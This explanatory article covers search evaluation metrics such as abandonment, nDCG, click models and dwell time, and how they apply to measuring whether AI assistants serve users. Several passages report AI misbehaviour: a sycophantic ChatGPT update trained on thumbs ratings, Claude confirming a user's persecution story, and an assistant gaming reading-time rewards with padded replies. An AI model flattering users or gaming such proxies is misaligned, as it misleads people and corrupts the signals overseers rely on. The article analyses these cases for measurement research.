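# What search engine metrics teach about measuring whether an AI assistant served its user

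## How search engines and AI assistants are measured

A search engine takes a few typed words and returns a page of ranked links, often with a direct answer above them. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT takes a message and writes a reply, and the exchange can last many turns. The companies that run these services want to know whether people got what they came for. They cannot observe that directly, so they rely on a log of what people typed, what the service showed them and what they did next. Search researchers have spent decades working out which parts of such a log indicate whether a person succeeded. Developers of assistants now collect similar records, and sometimes train their models on them.

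In the autumn of 2008, one person searched Google for "1 USD in GBP" and another for "taxi fare nyc from la guardia". Neither clicked on a result or searched again in the next 24 hours, so their behavior looks the same in Google's logs. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) took queries like these from the logs and examined their results pages. The exchange rate appeared in a calculator box and in the extracts under the links, so that person very likely left with the answer. The taxi fare did not appear anywhere on its results page.

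Search researchers use the term abandonment for a query followed by no click and no further query. They first took it for a sign of dissatisfaction and only later allowed for good abandonment, where the results page itself met the need, as Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) recount in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*. Li and colleagues could not tell the two apart from the log, which showed neither what the user needed nor whether the user had found it. They relied on their own judgement instead, but could not always decide. A search for "baby come back", for example, returned part of a song's lyrics, and they could only mark it as "maybe". People also stop for reasons unrelated to satisfaction, which accounted for one in five abandonments in *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), a study that collected searchers' own reasons for stopping.

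The marketing-software firm SparkToro estimates in *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) that 68% of US Google searches from January to April 2026 ended without a click, a figure that includes people who searched again. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 and recorded whether each Google search was followed by a click on a link, another Google search, a visit to some other site, or the end of the browsing session. People ended the session after 26% of results pages with an AI-written summary and 16% of pages without one. Browsing data alone cannot show whether the summaries answered the question, people gave up, or the kind of question that brings up a summary is also the kind people ask last.

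### Need, words, satisfaction and outcome

It is easy to confuse what a person needs, the words they type, how satisfied they feel afterwards, and whether they got what they needed. Many mistakes in this field come from measuring one of these and reporting it as another.

The user's need is the hardest to determine. User intent means what the person wants to know or do, and the typed words are only partial evidence of it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a Microsoft paper on testing changes to websites, gives the example of someone who searches for "Mahjong" and may want either an encyclopedia article or a game to play. *ORCAS-I* (2022), a collection of queries labelled by intent, uses a standard division of searches into informational (finding content on a topic), navigational (reaching a particular website) and transactional (doing something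 such as downloading a file). The "Mahjong" search could be informational or transactional, and the word alone isn't enough to tell which.

Librarians knew long before the web that a person's question may not fully express their need. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) draws on interviews with librarians to describe four levels of need. The need starts unexpressed, perhaps as only a vague dissatisfaction, then becomes a conscious but rambling description, and then a formal statement. Taylor calls the fourth level, the question put to the system, the compromised need because the person has recast it to suit what the files can deliver. A good librarian asks questions to work back to the original need. One interviewee recalled a man who wanted material on "contact terminals"; it took several exchanges about spring and soldered terminals to learn that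 he meant wrapped ones.

A traditional search engine has only the compromised version of the user's need to work with. An assistant can ask the user questions, which in principle brings it closer to the librarian's position. In both cases, the need may change as the user learns more, as Taylor pointed out.

Satisfaction is usually defined as the user's *perception* that their information need was met. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* and note that search researchers widely treat satisfaction as the gold standard for evaluation. A great practical advantage is that evaluators can ask users about it. Checking the outcome is harder, because someone has to know what the right answer was and what the user did with it.

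Users can be satisfied with a failed search or dissatisfied with a successful one, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) named both cases in their title, *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*. A person who reads a confident but wrong exchange rate leaves satisfied, while a person who finds the correct tax rule after forty irritating minutes may still give the service one star. Satisfaction with a wrong answer seems more worrying for assistants, because a fluent wrong answer shows few signs of being wrong. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) draws a similar distinction. The company wants people to leave "having done what you came for", but the document gives no method for observing whether they did. It says the company is working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

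### Feedback, sessions and proxies

Evidence about users comes in two forms. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the service records without asking, such as a click, a reworded question or a return the next day. Explicit feedback measures satisfaction more directly but needs the user's cooperation, whereas implicit feedback accumulates as people use the service. For the larger of their two datasets, for example, Wang and colleagues put a five-point rating card under AI-written overviews in a commercial search engine and collected 6,589 rated searches from about 5,400 people, barely more than one each. The dataset also includes about four recorded behaviours for each of those searches.

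Researchers usually group behaviour into sessions. Kohavi and colleagues start a session with a query and end it after 30 minutes of inactivity, the common convention in search research. Other studies use very different limits. Pew Research Center ended a browsing session once the user had left the browser for five seconds, SparkToro allowed ten seconds of inactivity on mobile phones, and Li and colleagues waited a full day before counting a query as abandoned. Someone who reads an answer and searches again a few minutes later has abandoned a search under some of these rules but not others, so abandonment rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

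Clicks, sessions and ratings are proxies, measures that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. A proxy failure occurs when the proxy improves but the thing it stands for does not. In the textbook example, a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing gave users very poor results and raised both queries and revenue per user.

Metrics more often mislead in less obvious ways. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) gave volunteers a browser extension that hid Google's AI Overviews from a random part of the group for two weeks. Among searches that would normally bring up an overview, 54% ended without a click to an outside site when the extension hid it, and 72% when it stayed visible. Yet the two groups reported virtually the same satisfaction with Google. A team that counted clickless searches as failures would have concluded that overviews hurt people,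 while a team that counted them as successes would have concluded that overviews helped. The survey supports neither conclusion, although it measured satisfaction only once, for Google as a whole, and could have missed small differences on particular searches.

The meaning of a signal can also change when the product around it changes. Search researchers have long considered it a good sign when a user's dwell time, the time they stay on a result after clicking it, is more than 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI overview appears at the top of the page, a long visit to a document further down may mean either that the overview left something out or that it answered the question so well that the user got curious and read on.

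### Choosing between two versions

Companies mostly use such signals to decide whether a change to the service is an improvement. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions, keeps them on it throughout, and compares the two groups' behaviour. The estimated effect is the average of some metric in group B minus its average in group A. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. The typical random error in the estimate usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of users, so a team needs four times as many users to halve it.

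Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment with a "Find a home" box on a Microsoft property site. The team showed six designs to randomly chosen groups of visitors, and the winning design raised revenue per user by almost 10%. Experiments like this matter because people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

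The overall evaluation criterion is the metric, or combination of metrics, that decides which version wins. The property site used average revenue per user, which made sense because the page earned referral fees, but revenue is not evidence of whether anyone found a home. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial from the Russian search company Yandex, describes the criterion as a behaviour metric "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service". Randomisation shows that the change moved the metric, but it does not test this assumption, so the metric may have moved for reasons other than better service.

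Budylin and colleagues want a metric to have two properties, directionality and sensitivity. A metric has directionality if it rises when a change helps users and falls when a change harms them. It has sensitivity if it moves detectably when a change has a real effect. A sensitive metric that moves in the wrong direction is worse than a noisy one, because it leads a team to ship harmful changes with confidence. A common protection is a guardrail metric, which the team isn't trying to improve but must not let get worse. Kohavi and colleagues, for instance, want revenue to rise only if visits per user do not fall.

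### How an assistant learns from a score

Search engines have long used behaviour to improve themselves as well as to compare versions; by 2009, Li and colleagues could already cite several systems that learned their rankings from clicks. With assistants the link between measurement and training is tighter. A developer begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The result is knowledgeable but not yet much of an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out what the company does next. It first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, and its basic cycle is short:

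1. The developer gives the model a prompt, and the model writes responses.
2. One or more reward signals score each response.
3. The developer updates the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A reward signal is the score that training pushes a model to raise. OpenAI combines several, including scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. If users' liking has enough weight in the combined score, a response that is slightly less correct but much more likable scores higher, and training moves the model toward such responses.

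Some scores are easy to compute, such as whether a sum is correct. Others depend on a human judgment or reaction, and during training the model writes many responses that no human will read. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judgment or reaction, and use its prediction as the reward signal. Search researchers have built similar models. *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric*, from Microsoft, describes a model that learned from users' explicit judgments to predict satisfaction from behaviour. Its predictions helped to separate clicks that led to satisfaction from those that did not, which improved estimates of relevance. Wang and colleagues train a language model to predict the one-to-five rating a user gave an AI overview. Their predictor can use what the user did afterwards, whereas a reward model scoring a new response usually has only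 the prompt and the response.

A reward model trained on ratings measures the user's outcome only indirectly, and errors can enter at every step. It predicts a rating, the rating is a proxy for satisfaction, and satisfaction may differ from the outcome.

### Monitoring, choosing and training

The same metric can be used to monitor a service, choose between versions of it, or train a model. In spring 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT for all three purposes in a single update. It added a reward signal based on them during training, looked at them again in the A/B test before launch, and watched user feedback after release. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

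These uses differ in how strongly they optimize the metric. A flawed metric on a monitoring dashboard misleads the people who read it but leaves the product unchanged. In an A/B test, people use the metric to choose among a few versions designed for other reasons, so the flaw does damage only if one of those versions happens to benefit from it. Training makes an enormous number of small adjustments, each towards a higher score, so if flattery raises the score, training will tend to produce flattery, even if nobody had thought of it. Years of good service on a dashboard therefore don't show that a proxy will remain reliable when used for training.

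Using one signal for several purposes also makes it less useful as a check. If a model was trained partly on thumbs-ups, a high thumbs-up rate in an A/B test partly reflects that the training worked as designed, and is much weaker evidence that users are better off.

### From search signals to conversations

Most search signals have a rough equivalent in a conversation, but the units of measurement don't match well. Agarwal and Sen had this problem when they sent another group of volunteers to Google's conversational AI Mode. A follow-up message there could be a new question, a refinement of the old one or a simple acknowledgement, so "one search" no longer had a clear meaning. They counted each whole conversation as one search, and acknowledged that this could inflate the number of clicks per search. The pairings below are approximate for the same reason.

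| Search signal | Nearest counterpart in a conversation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance label (a judge's grade for a result) | A rater's grade for a reply, or choice between two replies | A reply is new text, often shaped by earlier turns |
| Click on a result | Opening a cited link, or copying part of the reply | Many good replies call for neither |
| Dwell time | Time spent reading a reply | Long reading can mean interest or confusion |
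| Abandonment | No further message after a reply | Success and giving up look alike, as in search |
| Reformulation (a new query for the same need) | A message that rewords or corrects the request | Refining a request is also how normal conversation works |
| Queries per session | Messages per conversation | Some people want a long exchange |
| Return visits | Coming back over days or weeks | Habit or attachment can bring people back too |
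| Satisfaction survey | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A pleasing reply can earn a thumbs-up without being right |

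## Relevance labels from judges and ratings from users

Two of the signals in the table are opinions. Judges give relevance labels, and searchers give satisfaction ratings. A judge can take time, follow written guidelines and check facts, but has to guess what the searcher wanted. The searcher knows what they wanted but may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

### Scoring a ranking with a test collection

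Researchers mostly use relevance labels in test collections. A test collection has a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries (usually with a short description of what the searcher wants) and labels showing which documents are relevant to which query. To test a search engine, a researcher runs the queries and looks up the labels of the documents it returns. Labelling takes a lot of work, but afterwards anyone can test a new ranking method with little effort and without users. Many well-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluation exercises.

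The judges who write the labels never had the need themselves, so they read the description and decide whether each document fits it. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) lists the simplifying assumptions behind this method, most of them from the evaluation researcher Ellen Voorhees. The method assumes that a document is relevant if it is on the right topic, that its value doesn't depend on what the user has already read, and that the need stays the same throughout the search. It also assumes that one set of labels can stand for all users and that the judges have found essentially all the relevant documents. None of these assumptions is literally true, but the method only requires that a system with a better score also tends to serve real people better.

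The most common way to turn labels into a score is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). It adds up the value of the results and gives less weight to those further down, which users are less likely to reach:

DCG = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Here relᵢ is the label of the result in position i. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (excellent), labels of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the numerator, so one excellent result is worth more than two good ones. The denominator is 1 for the first position, 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third.

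Suppose a search engine returns three results with labels 3, 0 and 2. The score is 7/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 8.5. The best possible order is 3, 2, 0, which scores 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 8.89. The normalised score (nDCG) is the actual score divided by the ideal one, or 8.5/8.89 = 0.96. An irrelevant result in second place therefore lowers the score very little as long as the excellent one is on top. If the irrelevant result comes first and the excellent one last, the normalised score falls to 0.61.

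A normalised score of 1 means only that the documents are in the best possible order. If the best available document is barely useful, a ranking that puts it first can still score 1.

### Do better scores mean more successful searches?

For decades researchers used such scores without checking them against people doing tasks. Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) ran one of the first direct checks in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* They compared a basic method of weighting words in a ranking with a newer one, using 14 topics from earlier TREC exercises. The newer method raised average precision, another score based on relevance labels, by 81%. They then had 24 people, half librarians and half graduate students, search with both systems. Each person had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. People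 found 33% of the known answers with the basic system and 39% with the newer one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar topic.

The newer method's 81% gain in average precision shrank to 17.6% on the six new topics that the 24 people searched. People found 18.2% more answers with it, a similar gain, so the experiment may have been too small for a real benefit to reach significance. The results for single topics are harder to explain this way. People did no better on one topic where average precision more than quadrupled, and no worse on two where it fell.

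*Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (Turpin and Hersh, 2001) added a task in which people answered questions. According to *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008), users of the weaker system got the same proportion right but entered three times as many queries. On the task of listing many answers, the difference in the number of queries was not significant.

Smith and Kantor then made a search engine worse on purpose. They gave 36 people 12 topics each and asked them to mark good sources. For the middle four topics, a third of the participants still got normal Google results. Another third got results from rank 300 onwards, presented as the top ones, and the rest got a mixture of poor and better lists. One of the researchers graded the marked sources without knowing which system had produced them. People with the degraded systems were as successful as the others,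 because they changed how they searched.

This helps explain why labels and user success disagree. The labels correctly identify the worse list of results, but people make up for it with extra work, so their success rate stays about the same. A company that tracked only whether people eventually succeeded could ship a much worse ranking without noticing. Similarly, a ranking with a higher DCG may save users effort without helping them find anything they would otherwise have missed.

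Later studies found closer agreement, partly because they measured something other than success. *How Well Does Result Relevance Predict Session Satisfaction?* (Huffman and Hochster, 2007) compared relevance labels with satisfaction over whole search sessions at Google and found a "surprisingly strong" relationship. The relevance measure used only the first three results for the session's first query, as the blog post *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008) explains. It put much more weight on the top result when the query was navigational. Counting the pages viewed in the session improved the prediction slightly. However, judges who did not have the searcher's need supplied both the relevance labels and the satisfaction estimates, which may account for some of the agreement.

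Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, asked 296 people to choose between two rankings side by side. They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They used real rankings from 19 systems in a TREC exercise and chose pairs of similar quality. The majority preferred the ranking with the higher nDCG in 65% of 247 comparisons and the other ranking in 27%, and had no preference in the rest.

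Agreement was 72% when one of the rankings had no relevant result in its top ten, but only 58% when both had at least one. In the second case, counting the relevant results in the top ten was little better than chance. Labels seem more useful for detecting a failed search than for choosing between two decent ones, and a mature search engine mostly has to do the latter. Sanderson and colleagues also warn that a preference between two lists doesn't show that people would be more satisfied or more successful when searching with the preferred system. Their participants were also told to imagine they needed the information.

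### Asking the person who searched

When searchers rate their own results, no one else has to guess what they wanted. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, gave Microsoft employees a browser that prompted them to rate each result as they left it and the whole session when it ended. The employees were doing their own searches at work, so they rated the results against real needs.

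User ratings depend on who chooses to give them. Microsoft researchers Craswell and Radlinski wrote on Bing's blog in 2013 that a pop-up asking people whether they had succeeded would be intrusive and annoying. Most ratings therefore come from recruited participants or from users who choose to respond, and those users may be unusual. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Only 57% of the ratings will then be positive. Making the rating button easier to notice could change that figure without changing anyone's satisfaction.

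The timing of the question also affects what a rating can measure. Someone who rates a result on leaving it remembers it well but hasn't yet used the information, while someone who answers a week later may know that the advice failed but have forgotten which page it came from. Jiang, He and Allan collected judgments both during searches and without that context, and found no clear benefit from judging during the search. Asking whether a result was useful rather than relevant looked more promising, and adding judgments of four other aspects of each result consistently brought the labels closer to people's reported experience.

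Even a sincere, well-timed rating can fail to reflect the outcome. Hersh and colleagues asked their 24 searchers several questions after each topic and compared the replies with the share of answers they had found. People who thought the search was easy, or felt confident that they had found everything, had found more, but satisfaction with the results was not significantly related to how much they had found. People who knew the topic well found less, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 1977 survey of about 900 users of the medical database MEDLINE, in which 18% seemed dissatisfied even though they had retrieved many relevant documents.

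### From search results to an assistant's replies

Developers of assistants use both kinds of label. Hired annotators fill the role of relevance judges. An AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's replies according to written instructions, can also fill this role.

Labels are harder to reuse for an assistant's replies than for web pages, though. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) contrasts the finite set of documents that a search engine ranks with the infinite set of all possible texts that a language model in effect ranks. Once a judge has labeled a web page, the label can be used to evaluate any search engine that returns it, whereas a new model writes new replies that somebody has to judge from scratch. AI judges are attractive because they can do this cheaply, but like human annotators, they usually judge replies by the same standard for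 every user.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested how well that works. They recruited 115 people in China to plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with AI assistants, following their own preferences. After each conversation, the participants rated every reply from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the reply offered some inspiration but too little detail, and a 5 meant the participant couldn't think of a better one. The 8,060 ratings averaged 4.23, and 84% were 4 or 5.

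The researchers then tried several ways to predict these ratings. Some AI judges saw only the conversation and the reply. Another also received the user's profile and a summary of how that user had rated replies in other kinds of task, including what had separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. The researchers also tried reusing the rating the same person had given a similar earlier reply. The table compares the results on 6,474 replies. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no relationship. The last column is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the replies rated 3 or below and wrongly flags few others.

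| How the rating was predicted | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge without information about the user (best of five on each measure) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| The same user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AI judge with the user's profile and rating history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Reusing a user's old rating predicted the new one better than any judge that had read the new reply but knew nothing about the user. This is probably partly because some users rate more generously than others. That would also explain why old ratings were worse at identifying the replies that disappointed users, since a user's generosity doesn't show which reply went wrong. The judge with the user's history did better on both measures, so the history seems to contain information about taste as well as generosity.

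A stronger judge might need the history less. The main comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the researchers tested larger models only with the history included. The best of those, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a correlation of 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, which is still far from reliable. Most participants were students, and all the tasks involved planning, where preferences matter more than they would in doing arithmetic or looking up a date.

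These results are evidence against the assumption that one set of labels can represent all users. They also make average ratings harder to compare, because a new version of an assistant that attracts more generous raters will appear to have improved. Random assignment in an A/B test balances generous and strict users between the groups, but it cannot ensure that the same sort of people choose to leave a rating in each group.

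Wang, Guo and colleagues then built something close to a test collection for conversations, called PersTurnBench. At each of 300 points in past conversations, a new model writes the next reply, and the judge that has the user's history predicts how that user would have rated it. Like a traditional test collection, it allows controlled comparisons without recruiting users again. However, the model's reply never affects the rest of the conversation, so the benchmark cannot show whether asking the user a question would have helped two turns later. They present it as a way to screen models before a study with real users, which seems right given how loosely the judge agrees with people.

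### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Ratings can legitimately differ because of taste. It is a more serious problem when people give good ratings to replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for this in conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. It used AI classifiers to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might lead users to form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the assistant, or act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word, and users appeared to send them unchanged. A serious risk of false beliefs was the most common severe form, found in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

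To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. Thumbs-ups were again more common than average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much less common where users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own. This is partly because of how the classifiers recognised harm. A typical sign of an adopted belief was a user writing "you've opened my eyes", and people rarely say that and then leave a thumbs-down. Signs of the other two harms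 often included regret, such as "it wasn't me". The finding matters for measurement for the same reason. Ratings fell when users noticed that something had gone wrong, and people who have come to believe something false generally haven't noticed.

The study doesn't show that the harmful content caused the good ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who want an assistant to take charge may be generous raters anyway. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, which might have contained plenty of good advice. Still, the ratings were higher, when they should have been lower if users had disliked this behaviour at the time.

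Sharma and colleagues ran a related test on a preference model, a type of reward model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore did not reproduce the pattern in users' thumbs ratings, but it did little to reduce disempowering replies either.

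### Where judges and users go wrong

Judges' most basic error is misreading what the searcher wants. Craswell and Radlinski give the example of the query "florida songs", which could mean songs about the state or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. Trained experts have difficulty guessing which, and more training would not help, because only the searcher knows. An annotator who reads a single message to an assistant has the same problem. Reading more of the conversation helps, but the annotator still doesn't know how much detail the user likes, and may not notice how much work the user had to do to get a usable answer.

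Users rarely misread their own need in that way, but they judge quality poorly. Craswell and Radlinski describe two pages with the same health information, one from a national health institute and the other from an abandoned blog with a single entry. A user may be content with either, so Bing paid trained judges to prefer the better source. Of the 1,307 comments Sanderson and colleagues collected explaining users' preferences, 332 mentioned that results were on topic and only 16 mentioned quality or authority. Ratings also vary with how generous users are and which users respond. In the Claude data, ratings were higher where people had apparently been misled.

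Users can tell better whether an assistant's reply addressed what they meant, and judges with time and expertise can tell better whether it was true. Both will miss some errors. If a reply contains a plausible mistake about a drug interaction, the user has no reason to doubt it, and an annotator without medical training may not either. More ratings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Someone would have to check the claim or find out what happened to the patient.

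## Clicks, reading time and the users who give no feedback

Few people rate search results, but a large search engine records an enormous number of clicks. Unlike most ratings, a click comes before the user has read the page. The user chooses among the results they noticed, based on the title, web address and short extract shown for each. A click therefore can't show whether there was a better result further down that the user never looked at.

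People also click for different reasons. In *Incorporating Clicks, Attention and Satisfaction*, Chuklin and de Rijke (2016) showed raters single extracts and asked whether they would open the full page. Of those who would, 42% wanted to confirm information already in the extract. In a click log, they would look the same as people still searching for the answer.

### What people look at before they click

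Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, used an eye tracker to record which search results people looked at. They asked 34 Cornell students to answer ten questions using Google. Five questions involved finding a particular page, and five a particular fact. The eye tracker worked properly for 29 of the students.

The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked on the first far more. They mostly read from the top down. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. They looked at the result just below their click only about half the time.

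The top result may have received more clicks because it was better. To test this, the researchers secretly rearranged Google's results for a new group of students. Of the 16 with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. Separate judges ranked the extracts by how promising they looked.

In the normal and swapped groups combined, when the judges preferred the first extract, students clicked only on the first result 34 times and only on the second twice. When the judges preferred the second extract, students clicked only on the first result 15 times and only on the second 9 times. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because users seem to trust the search engine's order over their own reading of the extracts. The counts come from just 11 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction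 was the same in both groups. Trust bias is one part of position bias, the tendency to look at and click on higher-placed results whatever their quality.

The students relied partly on their own judgment of the results. When the page was reversed, the average position of a click moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But students with the reversed page settled for worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average result ranked 3.27 in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 for the other two groups. People choose the best of what they see, so a click can be weaker evidence of a good result when the page it comes from is poor.

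The researchers concluded that clicks are more reliable when read as comparisons between results. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 80.8% of the time in the first experiment, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy was similar when the results were shown in reverse order. However, a click on the top result produces no comparison.

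Another rule assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one just below it. It matched the judges more often, 84.1% of the time, but a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would have produced 62.4% agreement, because Google's order was already fairly good.

### Correcting clicks for position

Comparisons between clicked and skipped results leave most clicks unused. To use all of them, researchers need to estimate how much of a result's success came from its position. The usual starting point is the examination model, which assumes that people click on a result only if they see it and find it attractive. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) uses this version:

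P(click) = P(seen) × P(attractive)

The probability that a user sees a result depends only on its position. Attractiveness, the probability that a user who sees the result will click on it, depends only on the query and the result.

Suppose that 90% of users look at the first position and 45% look at the fourth. A search engine shows one result in each position 1,000 times. The first gets 180 clicks and the fourth gets 135. Dividing each click rate by the probability of being seen gives:

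- First position: 0.180 / 0.90 = 0.20
- Fourth position: 0.135 / 0.45 = 0.30

The fourth result got fewer clicks but attracted a larger share of the people who saw it, so it should probably move up.

An equivalent method weights each click by 1 divided by the probability that the result was seen. Clicks in the first position then count as 1.11 each and clicks in the fourth as 2.22, for totals of 200 and 300. Researchers call this probability a propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses it to train rankings from clicks, and notes that the estimate is right on average only if every position has some chance of being seen. If that chance is very small, a single click can change the estimate a lot. For example, if only 1% of users look at a position, each click there counts as 100, and a result shown 1,000 times has an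 estimated attractiveness of 0.2 after two clicks and 0.3 after three.

The probabilities in this example are invented. A real search engine has to estimate them, and can do this by showing the same result in different positions at random. The result is equally attractive in every position, so if it gets clicks 18% of the time in the first position and 9% in the fourth, users must look at the fourth position half as often as the first. This ratio is enough to compare results. The 2018 paper obtains such ratios without deliberate swaps, from the logs of several ranking methods that had placed the same results in different positions.

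All of this depends on having the right model of how users click. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) points out that nobody knows the true process behind a click log, so researchers assume one and calculate the propensities from it. If people stop reading once they find a good result, for instance, the chance that they reach the fourth result depends on the quality of the first three. Position is a poor guide to attention on pages with answer boxes and side panels, so Chuklin and de Rijke also use an item's type, size and place on the page to predict whether a user saw it.

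Trust bias needs a further correction, since it affects people who have seen the result. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a model with an extra term:

P(click) = α × P(preferred) + β

Both α and β depend on the position, and β is the probability of a click from someone who doesn't prefer the result. Suppose α is 0.85 and β is 0.05 for the first position above. Its 180 clicks then imply a preference of (0.18 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.15. Correcting only for whether people saw the result would have given 0.20, which is about a third too high.

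### How long people stay

Even a perfectly corrected click shows only that the extract looked promising. Search companies therefore also use dwell time, and usually count a user as satisfied if the visit lasts at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) traces this rule to the 2005 study of Microsoft employees by Fox and colleagues.

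The 30-second rule is easy to apply, but people need different amounts of time for different pages. Kim and colleagues give two examples from a commercial search engine's logs in which the rule gives the wrong result. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, but assessors judged the click unsatisfactory. They judged another click satisfactory after only 19 seconds, when someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan visited an easy page.

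To see how the right threshold varies, the researchers compared dwell times across 104,000 clicks. They treated the half that were followed by a reworded query as dissatisfied and the rest as satisfied. Satisfied clicks began to outnumber dissatisfied ones after about 160 seconds on easy pages, 175 seconds on moderately difficult pages and more than 200 seconds on difficult pages.

These thresholds are much longer than 30 seconds partly because the two groups were the same size. In a separate sample of ordinary searches, assessors judged 82.8% of clicks satisfactory. When most clicks are satisfactory, even a much shorter visit is more likely than not to be a satisfied one. The threshold therefore depends on the quality of the search engine as well as on the page.

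Kim and colleagues then tested several ways of predicting the assessors' judgments on 3,204 clicks, again split evenly so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Query and page (topic, reading level and similar), without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Query and page, plus raw dwell time | 74.2% |
| Query and page, plus dwell time relative to what is typical for such a click | 80.9% |

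Dwell time alone was barely better than chance, and it added almost nothing to the other information until the researchers adjusted it for the kind of page. The assessors could see the query and the page when they guessed how the user felt, which may have made the query and page look more informative than they are.

*Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction*, based on logs from a large search engine, reports that satisfied users also behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or groups of similar users predict satisfaction better than one model for everyone. Reading time is measured crudely, too. Kim and colleagues counted the time from a click to the next click or query, which includes any time the user spent away from the screen.

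An assistant's developer could time how long users spend on a reply, and would have to adjust for length and difficulty in the same way. Using reading time as a reward signal would add another problem, because an assistant writes its own replies, unlike a search engine, which ranks pages that other people wrote. The assistant could increase reading time by making its replies longer or harder to follow.

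### Mixing two rankings in one list

A company often only wants to know which of two rankings is better. An A/B test can answer this, but people vary so much in how they search that it may need millions of queries to detect a difference, as Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski (2015) note in *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*. Interleaving avoids much of this variation by showing each person a single list that mixes results from both rankings.

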